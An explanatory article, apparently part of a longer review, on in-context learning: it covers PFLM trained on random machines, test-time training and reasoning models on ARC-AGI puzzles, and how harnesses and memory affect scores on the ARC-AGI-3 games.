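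Any remaining nodes never appear in the output, but they influence later bytes and so act as hidden memory. Most nodes change at every step, while a few change only once every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps. These slow nodes create long-range patterns, as a topic does in an article.

The training program drew a new machine for every sequence, so memorising one would not have helped. To predict the next byte well, the network had to work out from the earlier bytes how that machine behaved. PFLM has about 300 million weights and trained on 150 billion bytes. The sequences grew from about a thousand bytes to about a million over the course of training.

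#### The test on Wikipedia

The researchers then fixed the weights and gave PFLM Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = average of −log₂(probability given to the byte that came next)

A network that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values has a loss of 8 bits, and each bit less doubles the probability it gives the right byte. PFLM's loss began at 8 bits in all six languages and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, after a million bytes (roughly 200,000 English words). The typical probability it gave the right byte therefore rose from 0.4% to between 19% and 54%.

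The figures are in bits per byte, so they do not show which languages are easiest to learn. An English letter takes up one byte and a Chinese character three, so a loss of one bit per byte means about one bit per letter in English and three per character in Chinese.

PFLM still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge this but do not give a figure for the gap. The gap must be widest at the start of a text, when PFLM has no information about the language and a text-trained model already has a vocabulary and a grammar.

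A falling loss can come from simple learning, such as counting which letters are common and which tend to follow each other. To see whether PFLM does more than this, the researchers compared it with three simpler methods on six other kinds of data. One of these methods, PPMd, is a compression program that counts what has followed each recent string of bytes, so it also learns from the context alone.

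| Data | Best simpler method, bits per byte | PFLM, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 4.90 | 4.18 |
| Piano music | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Source code | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Proteins | 4.13 | 3.89 |
| Molecules | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| DNA | 1.99 | 1.94 |

PFLM did best on all six. Its loss was about 15% lower than PPMd's on source code and speech, though on DNA it was only slightly better than a method based on pairs of neighbouring letters. These results show that PFLM finds patterns the simpler methods miss. The paper does not report the same comparison for Wikipedia, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on ordinary prose comes from more than counting.

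#### Numbers

PFLM also had to learn about numbers from scratch. Given the numbers from 2 upwards, it began to write the next one correctly by the time they had three digits, if no carry was needed. It could handle a carry by the time they had four digits, and a carry across several nines, as in 12,999 to 13,000, by the time they had five.

PFLM needed many examples to learn to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. Its accuracy at judging whether a sum exceeded a third number fell similarly, from 93% to 62%. People also find close numbers harder to compare, and the researchers compare PFLM's performance to the rough number sense of young children. An exact rule for comparing digits would work equally well for close and distant numbers,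 so PFLM had probably learned an approximation.

#### The role of real text in the design

PFLM's training data contained no real text, but text influenced the design. The researchers chose the training settings of their random machines, such as the range of sizes and the amount of noise, by how well the trained network predicted natural language. They also showed that suitably configured machines produce sequences that statistically resemble text, with a few very common symbols, many rare ones and dependencies over hundreds of bytes.

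A handful of settings cannot contain the vocabulary of Hindi, so PFLM must have learned the details of each language from the prompt. However, the result does not show that training on arbitrary sequences would have worked as well. As with TabPFN, people chose a prior to suit the data they had in mind, and training produced a learner for that prior.

### Training on random programs

A more ambitious approach avoids choosing a particular kind of data. Solomonoff's prior covers all computer programs and favours short ones. It gives an ideal predictor for any sequence a program can produce, though no real machine can compute its predictions exactly.

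Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained transformers to approximate this ideal. They generated the training sequences by running random programs on universal Turing machines, simple machines that can carry out any computation. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe this as the work closest to their own. The main difference is that Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted a predictor for anything a program can produce, while PFLM's prior favours sequences that resemble natural data.

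PFLM's results on four mathematical sequences show how far it is from Solomonoff's ideal. Each sequence uses only two symbols, so random guessing gives a loss of one bit per symbol.

| Sequence | Bits per symbol after a million symbols |
|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro, which depends on the binary digits of each position | 0.04 |
| Kolakoski, which describes the lengths of its own runs | 0.13 |
| Whether each whole number is prime | 0.28 |
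| The binary digits of π | 1.00 |

The first result is impressive because no two positions in the Rudin–Shapiro sequence are correlated, so a method that looks only for such correlations would find nothing. The result for primes is more modest. For numbers near one million, a predictor that uses only the frequency of primes has a loss of 0.37 bits. Ruling out even numbers would reduce this to 0.30, and also ruling out multiples of three would reduce it to 0.25. PFLM could therefore have achieved its loss of 0.28 by learning little more than that primes are odd.

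PFLM did no better than guessing on the digits of π. A short program can calculate these digits, so Solomonoff's predictor would eventually give that program most of the weight and make almost no further errors. PFLM's random machines are very unlikely to produce the digits of π, and a million of these machines did not help it find the rule.

A broad prior is not enough to make a good learner, however. The noise in PFLM's machines gives every finite sequence of bytes some probability. So does a prior that treats all sequences as equally likely, but a predictor with that prior never learns anything, as the no free lunch theorems imply. Random programs rarely produce sequences like English, and a network of limited size has to divide its capacity among everything it sees in training. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich do not compare their network with one trained on random programs, so it is unknown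 how much their narrower prior helps with language.

### What text could still contribute

Some of the information a language model uses to respond to a prompt has to come from outside the prompt. After a million bytes of Wikipedia, PFLM might predict that a nationality will follow a person's name, but it would have no basis for predicting that Marie Curie was Polish unless the articles had mentioned it. Qwen3 improved with ordinary 0s and 1s, which suggests that familiarity matters even for tasks with almost no meaning.

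Text might also improve the learning procedure itself, since it is full of definitions, worked examples and corrections. Some in-context learning evidently does not require human text, but these experiments do not measure how much of a language model's breadth depends on it. To find out, researchers would need to train similar networks with and without text and test them on the same wide range of tasks. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest training conventional language models on both real text and artificial sequences to see whether they become better at learning from context.

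## Why did updating the weights help on ARC puzzles, and is it still needed?

Researchers have given ARC puzzles to language models, to networks that never saw text, and to models whose weights change for each new puzzle. In 2024, most language models solved few of the puzzles from the examples in the prompt alone, but small ones did far better after researchers briefly updated their weights on those examples. This suggested that in-context learning was a poor substitute for ordinary training when a task was really new. But by late 2026, models that kept their weights fixed and wrote out long reasoning were beating a leading system built on such updates, even on the same hardware.

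### The puzzles

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to seven demonstrations that pair an input grid of coloured cells with an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "every shape with a hole in it turns red", and produce the output for a new input. An answer counts only if every cell is right, though solvers normally get two attempts.

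Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of this, because a system can get one with enough practice or built-in knowledge. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, based on simple ideas such as shape, symmetry and counting.

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, and hidden ones for contests. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 1,000 training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles, and 240 hidden ones. Its puzzles often combine several rules, require steps that build on each other, or include symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. People can solve all of them without prior training.

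### How test-time training works

Test-time training means briefly updating a model's weights on the demonstrations of the very task it is about to answer. The best-known account of it for language models is by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They turned each puzzle's demonstrations into many practice puzzles:

1. Hide the output of one demonstration and keep the others as examples. Three demonstrations give three of these "leave-one-out" puzzles.
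2. Rotate or mirror all the grids in a practice puzzle. A square has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a mirror image), so three practice puzzles become 24.
3. Train a small set of extra weights to predict the outputs in the practice puzzles.
4. Give the updated model the real puzzle in several rotated and mirrored versions, turn its answers back, and take a vote.
5. Discard the extra weights before the next puzzle.

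Rotating a puzzle can change its rule. If shapes fall to the bottom of the grid in the original, they fall to one side in a copy rotated 90 degrees. The copy is still a valid puzzle because all its grids are rotated the same way and follow the same new rule. Reordering the examples or swapping colours produces more copies, and Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle.

The extra weights come from a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

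new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain 524,288, about 3% as many. A prompt can also have the same effect as a weight change, but the equivalent change differs from token to token, while the LoRA weights stay the same for the whole puzzle.

The vote has two rounds. The first keeps the three most common answers from each rotation or reflection, and the second picks the two most common answers overall, one for each permitted attempt.

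### What the updates gained

Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles, then measured how much test-time training added. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a model with eight billion weights went from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of this gain may come from the voting, which they added at the same time. Their method reached 53.0% with another group's fine-tuned model and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs, compared with 60.2% for the average person.

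They tested parts of the method on a sample of 80 puzzles, using a model with one billion weights.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No updates | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the examples in each practice puzzle | 26 |
| One set of extra weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No rotations or other transformations | 13 |

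The paper gives the first two figures as percentages, but they match its other results only if they are counts of puzzles. For example, it describes a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, which is 11 out of 29.

The method also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that mostly use language, such as putting adjectives in the right order. Here the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles and couldn't rotate the examples. The model scored 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with ten in the prompt and 57.8% after training on leave-one-out tasks made from the same ten. Accuracy improved greatly on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on true-or-false logical expressions. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the method helps less with step-by-step calculation than with recognising patterns, although they consider the question open.

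### Why the updates might help

Updating the weights could teach the model the puzzle's rule, adapt it to an unfamiliar format, or improve its use of the examples in the prompt. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments give some support to each.

Adapting to the format probably doesn't explain most of the gain on ARC. The Llama models had already trained on many synthetic puzzles before the updates, so coloured grids written as text were no longer new to them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a more direct test on ARC-AGI-1. Updating the weights on a puzzle's demonstrations improved accuracy, but not when the demonstrations had wrong outputs in the same format. Correct outputs therefore matter, but adapting to the format may still help, because training on wrong outputs could also teach a wrong rule that cancels out the benefit.

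There is stronger evidence that the updates help the model use the examples in its prompt. A model trained on single pairs solved 11 fewer ARC puzzles than one trained on practice puzzles, although both kinds of training used the same grids. If the updates only stored a rule, the two should have done about equally well. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on single pairs scored 51.5%, only one point above ordinary prompting. Practice puzzles train the model to infer a missing output from other examples, which is what it has to do in the real puzzle. After the updates, a Llama model with three billion weights also no longer did better than one with one billion, as might happen if the smaller model's main weakness was in using its examples.

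The results for shared weights are harder to interpret. One set of extra weights for all 80 puzzles kept most of the gain, which means much of what the model learned from the updates was useful beyond a single puzzle. But the shared weights were trained on the demonstrations of every test puzzle and could have stored something about each rule. Sharing weights improved the results on BIG-Bench Hard. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the language tasks there are easy to tell apart and that some help with others, while ARC puzzles all look alike to the model and may interfere with each other.

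### Learning a puzzle without pretraining

Networks with no pretraining make it easier to see whether updates can teach a rule. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) studies two small networks on the 400 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. VARC has 18 million weights and treats a puzzle as a picture to transform. TRM has 7 million and refines its answer by running the same layers repeatedly. Neither learns from text, and both train on a puzzle's demonstrations instead of receiving them in a prompt.

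The researchers measured the amount of training on each puzzle as

pairs shown = demonstrations × versions of the puzzle × times each version is shown

Three demonstrations in 51 versions, each shown 100 times, give a network 15,300 training pairs. The larger of the two training budgets used 300,300. The researchers tested each network with all 20 combinations of the two budgets, two numbers of versions and five amounts of pretraining.

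| Network | Best score without pretraining | Best score with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |

VARC's result without pretraining is good evidence that weight updates can teach a network new rules. The network started with random weights for each puzzle, so it had no stored tasks to locate, yet it solved over a third of the puzzles. People supplied some knowledge through the network's design and the choice of transformations, but they didn't supply the rules.

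More training on each puzzle helped in every comparison, typically by five or six percentage points. Using 1,001 versions instead of 51 helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. Extra pretraining did not always help VARC either. With the larger budget, VARC took about half an hour per puzzle on one graphics processor, compared with two to three minutes with the smaller budget.

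The study is a limited test of the competing explanations. Neither network reads examples from a prompt, so the study cannot show whether updates improve that skill. Every setting included some updates, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

The same paper describes an earlier method, Embed-TTT, that more clearly separates locating a rule from learning one. It first trains only a single task token, a short list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. Training this token alone solved a significant share of the puzzles, and then training the whole network brought a moderate further gain. Much of test-time training may therefore be finding the right setting for operations the network already has, similar to what a function vector does in a language model.

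Weight updates may also help by adding computation. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each step of gradient descent takes one attention layer, so the network's depth limits how many steps it can take while reading a prompt, a limit that test-time training doesn't have. Large language models may not learn from prompts this way, but the comparison suggests that another source of extra computation, such as written reasoning, could provide some of the same benefit.

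### The contests of 2024 and 2025

The ARC Prize Foundation runs annual contests on the hidden puzzles. During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. A team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% with a language model that trained further on each puzzle's demonstrations.

In 2025 the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2, and two NVIDIA researchers competing as NVARC won with a score of 24.03%. They followed the ARChitects' design, using a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the released version works. Its developers cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, mostly colours, and trained it on 3.26 million samples from about 105,000 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic.

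For each new puzzle, the system trains LoRA weights on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, made from eight symmetries and 16 rearrangements of the colours. It then builds possible answers one token at a time and drops any whose total probability falls below 0.2. At most five complete answers can pass for any one version of the puzzle, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Finally, the model calculates the probability of each surviving answer in eight new versions of the puzzle.

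By then, closed models with fixed weights could score higher at a greater cost. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, compared with $0.20 for NVARC's system. The closed models could not enter the contest because ARC Prize allows no internet access during evaluation, a restriction also stated in the Foundation's 2026 rules.

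### Fixed weights and written reasoning

Reasoning models write out possible rules and test them against the demonstrations before they answer. OpenAI announced o3, the first reasoning model to do very well on ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024. In a comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, o3 scored 82.8%, far above their best combined system. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 had scored about 21%, so written reasoning did not guarantee a high score.

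More recent tests show how much the writing matters when the weights are the same. Nguyen and Trinh cite the Foundation's results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Reasoning before the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Low effort | 22.8% |
| Very high effort | 42.4% |

At very high effort, the model cost $0.45 per puzzle. When it had to answer immediately, it could hardly use the demonstrations. With the same weights and demonstrations, it solved over 40% of the puzzles when it could work through them in writing. This is still in-context learning in the sense that the weights don't change, but the model is searching for a rule and checking it as well as reading examples. It learned to reason this way partly through training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone can do.

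Nguyen and Trinh trained the model to give the right grid directly, using 37,201 examples, and it scored only 2.1%. They also trained a version on explanations that stated a puzzle's rule without the search that led to it. This version solved 9 of 172 test grids, compared with 37 for a version trained on the model's own successful reasoning. Most of its answers began with a "solution summary", and none of those were correct. The two versions' training sets also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the model needs to explore possible rules before stating one.

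In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh compared models with and without weight updates on the contest's four graphics processors, under its 12-hour limit for all the hidden puzzles. The scores are for the 120 puzzles the Foundation calls semi-private.

| System | Updates weights on each puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, frozen and without its search | No | 10.4% |
| NVARC's model as released | Yes | 29.0% |
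| The same model after more training on real puzzles, with better scheduling | Yes | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with written reasoning | No | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with written reasoning | No | 56.7% |

The first two rows overstate the effect of the updates, because the frozen version also had no search and relied on another model to choose among its answers. The researchers also ran it only once. In a closer comparison without the full search, updates raised the number of correct answers from two to three on 18 real test grids, and from two to six on 30 synthetic puzzles. These samples are too small to give a reliable estimate for real puzzles.

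The two Qwen3.8 models are much larger than NVARC's, with 27 and 125 billion weights, so the table does not separate the effect of written reasoning from that of size. But all the systems had the same hardware and time limit, and those with fixed weights scored higher. Nguyen and Trinh had fine-tuned the 27-billion-weight model on its own correct reasoning before the contest, which made no measurable difference to its accuracy on a single attempt. They did not fine-tune Flash-Next, although they removed some of its components to save memory.

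Most of the 27-billion-weight model's improvement on this hardware, from 26.8% to 44.0%, came from better use of the available time. The model was right about half the time or more at most reasoning lengths when it finished naturally, but only 8% of the time when it hit a limit of 64,000 tokens and had to answer. Allowing longer attempts on every puzzle lowered the contest score to 18.9%, because the system ran out of time before answering many puzzles.

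Nguyen and Trinh also had the model write a short program for its rule after each answer, then ran the program on the demonstrations. In one test, 98 programs reproduced every demonstration, but only 76 of them gave the right answer for the new grid. Checking a rule against the demonstrations is therefore useful, but it cannot always identify the intended rule.

### The results of December 2026

The Foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. The winning systems are open source and run offline, so they could not have called a company's closed model during the test.

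Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Test-time adaptation can mean updating weights, but people also use the term for methods that only change the prompt or search for a program. The winning score shows that an offline system can solve nearly all of these puzzles, but not whether weight updates were necessary.

A program search can solve some ARC puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver that looks for the shortest program that accounts for a puzzle's grids, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods solved partly different puzzles.

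### How far a network can get without text

Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles. A model can therefore solve a substantial share of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without pretraining on text.

Earlier networks of this kind had done well mainly on ARC-AGI-1.

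| System without text pretraining | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | About 20–34% | 4% |
| TRM | About 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |

The first two rows come from ARC Prize. The third comes from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which describes a transformer trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trained on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations together with the training puzzles, so it could apply what it learned from one puzzle to another.

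VARC did better on the first test. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, report 60.4%, about the same as an average person. But VARC's pretraining normally includes hundreds of thousands of extra examples, generated by programs that people wrote to imitate the public training puzzles. A single VARC network scored 54.5% with these examples, while Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck got at most 40.0% without them. So a network trained without text can still get a lot of human knowledge from its training puzzles.

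### Public puzzles in the training data

The puzzles measure the ability to learn new rules only if the rules are new to the solver. The public ones have been online for years, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3 may have seen some in pretraining. Their combined system scored 61.9% on the public evaluation puzzles but 47.5% on hidden ones. They suggest the score dropped because the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, but prior exposure to the public puzzles could also explain part of the drop.

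A model can't memorise the answers to hidden puzzles, but it can practise on similar ones. Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 records of real public puzzles, many of which appeared twice because ARC-AGI-2 reuses puzzles from the first version. Its average score on the hidden puzzles rose from 29.0% to 31.7%. The practice was legitimate, but it means a score depends partly on how familiar the model is with the kinds of rules Chollet and colleagues tend to write.

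Practice on unrelated rules did not have this effect. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules that behaved differently from one another, and checked that simple shortcuts could not solve them. A model trained on these and the real puzzles scored 28.6%, no better than the original model. Training on another set of 36,000 synthetic puzzles raised accuracy from 5.8% to 61.7% on new puzzles from the same generator, but correct answers on 47 real test grids fell from nine to eight. The synthetic puzzles looked different from real ones in several ways, such as always using six colours, so a more realistic set might work better. As in the experiments on linear functions, a large number of training tasks was not enough when they covered the wrong range.

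## Can learning within a context stand in for learning that lasts?

An ARC puzzle comes with demonstrations, but people often have to collect their own evidence by trying things and seeing what happens. A language model can do this too if its prompt contains a record of its actions and their results. On ARC Prize's newest test, a set of unfamiliar games, the best models now learn to play with fewer actions than a typical person. But the weights stay fixed, so whatever a model has learned about a game disappears with the context unless the model or its software saves it. Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is.

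### Learning from one's own actions

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent normally learns by trial and error while training changes its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In 2022, Laskin, Wang and colleagues showed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* that a transformer can also learn by trial and error with its weights fixed.

They trained ordinary agents on many related tasks and kept the whole record of each agent's training, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from the earlier part of the record. Because the agents improved during training, the transformer could predict their later actions well only by working out what a slightly better attempt would look like.

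On new tasks, such as finding a hidden target in a small room, the transformer began badly and improved as the context filled with its own actions and rewards. It improved in fewer attempts than the agents whose records it had learned from. The method worked only if the context was long enough to hold several attempts, because a single attempt shows little improvement.

This transformer, like those that learned to fit linear functions, had trained only on learning problems, so the result does not show whether language models can learn from their own actions.

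### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests this with a set of small turn-based games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. The player has to discover which cells form objects, what the actions do and how to win.

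The score compares how many actions the player needs on each level with how many people need when playing the game for the first time. A player scores 100% by completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Trying every action in turn may finish a level, but it earns a low score. The baseline is stricter than average human play. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

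The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. It solved 92.5% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Several models released later in the year show a similar gap. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.8% on the games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. These games evidently require more than inferring a rule from demonstrations, although GPT-5.6 Sol's low score also had a more mundane cause.

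### What the model could remember

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how its calls are chained. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble on the benchmark to the official harness, which discarded the private reasoning the model wrote before each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

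OpenAI changed two settings to match the ones in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. (The 7.8% comes from a separate set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, so it is not comparable with the 38.3%.)

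OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, because a standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while a company's own settings show what its customers would get.

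By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort and the cost of each full test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
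|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning before each move helped a lot under the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. One likely explanation is that much of the extra reasoning went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out on earlier turns. Higher reasoning effort also cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

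GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. The model had to choose which evidence to collect, turn it into rules and act on them, which goes well beyond matching a new input to a similar example.

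Later models show the same gap between harnesses. Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score under the Standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize's list of results has it at 97.7%, which must be its score with the adapter, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes only these two harnesses for such models.

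### How much of the credit belongs to the harness?

Zeng and colleagues went further than OpenAI with a harness called Schema. The model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and revises the program whenever a prediction fails. It also uses the program to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has three very different scores on the public games with the same weights.

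| Harness | What carries over between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest dropped | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | The model's reasoning, with older material summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | A tested program of the game's rules | 95.4% |

The last score is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they build a harness, so the harness may not help on other games. In the benchmark's technical report, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

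Despite these differences, the model still does most of the learning with OpenAI's settings. The settings contain no information about any game and no advice on how to play. They only preserve what the model saw, did or wrote, as a notebook would for a person. Schema contributes more, because people decided that the model should form a theory and test it, as a physicist would. Even so, the model has to discover each game's rules.

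Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab make a broader case for harnesses in a July 2026 post, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*. According to shashikant86, in *RLM Code*, they argue that the ability to handle new tasks can come from a harness that controls what the model sees, how it divides the work, and where it stores intermediate results, as well as from training a larger model on more tasks and longer contexts. Zhang studies recursive language models, which can pass parts of a long task to further language model calls and combine the answers.

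Suppose a user wants to know how many of 10,000 letters contain a complaint. The letters may not fit in one prompt, and even if they did, counting over so much text is unlike most of what the model saw in training. A harness can split the letters into 200 batches of 50, ask the model to count the complaint letters in each batch, and add up the results. Each call is then a familiar task. On this view, a system can succeed at something new without the model learning anything new, much as a chain of known subtasks can carry out a task with a prior of zero.

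In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang applies the idea to a benchmark on which leading models scored below 10%. Its problems combine smaller ones that the models can solve separately, and its creators concluded that the models cannot handle the combination. Zhang doubts this conclusion because the low scores may result from how the models are used.

The claim that a strategy carries over between tasks with the same structure has some independent support. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, notes that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the effect with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Hurley then looked for the opposite effect, in which a model trained to combine results in one way wrongly does so on a task that needs another. The trained model never made this mistake more often than the original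 model, but the test was too small to settle much. On the same 13 pairs, the measured change in accuracy was −0.077 with one random seed and −0.462 with another.

The argument leaves open who finds the right way to divide a task. In the letters example, a person could write the plan in advance. If the model writes the plan, it has done the harder part, and the harness only provides a place to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is an example of the second case, because the adapter did not tell the model to write one.

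More elaborate harnesses do not always help. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that dividing a task too finely or restricting the model's choices too much can reduce success. Harnesses that specified only the first steps and left the rest to the model could do better than complete workflows.

The ARC-AGI-3 contest for open models produced similar evidence. Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in mid-2026, had a Qwen model with 27 billion weights play by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The third-placed entry included a system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but that system was fully switched off in its best run. Tufa Labs later won the final contest with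 a score of 72.56%.

The models have also improved. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in late July, about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's score two weeks earlier. By December, the best score under the Standard harness was 81.2%. A harness can stop a capable model from losing what it has learned, but memory and tools do little for a model that cannot use them. One harness on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* provided both memory and code execution but scored 5.2% on the public games.

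### When the context ends

All this learning happens within a single game. The Standard harness carries a model's notes through one environment, and a model can score highly without playing its hundredth game any better than its first. People usually keep some of what they learn, and they get better at a job over months without rereading a record of everything that has happened to them.

The simplest remedy is a longer context. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is enough for a large manual or a long project, but an assistant that handles 100,000 tokens a day would fill it in ten days. Longer contexts also require more computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons a standard transformer makes to process it.

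Notes take less compute. A model can write down what it has learned, and the harness can put the notes in the next prompt. People can read and correct them, and other models can use them. But somebody has to decide what to write before knowing what will matter later, and some skills are hard to put into words. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the process to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions, which he argued would fail however good the instructions were.

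Some notes lose much less information than others. In the paper that won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 research track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, the model gets a complete history of its observations and actions and can search it with code. The model doesn't have to choose in advance what to keep, but it does have to search for the right things.

The remaining option is to train the new knowledge into the weights. Test-time training does this for one ARC puzzle at a time, then discards the changes. Keeping them is harder, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Networks trained for a very long time can also gradually lose the ability to learn.

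In 2024, Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed a remedy for the second problem, called continual backpropagation. It regularly gives a few little-used units in the network new random weights, so that some part of the network is always ready to learn. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They have not yet reached their target of an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts.

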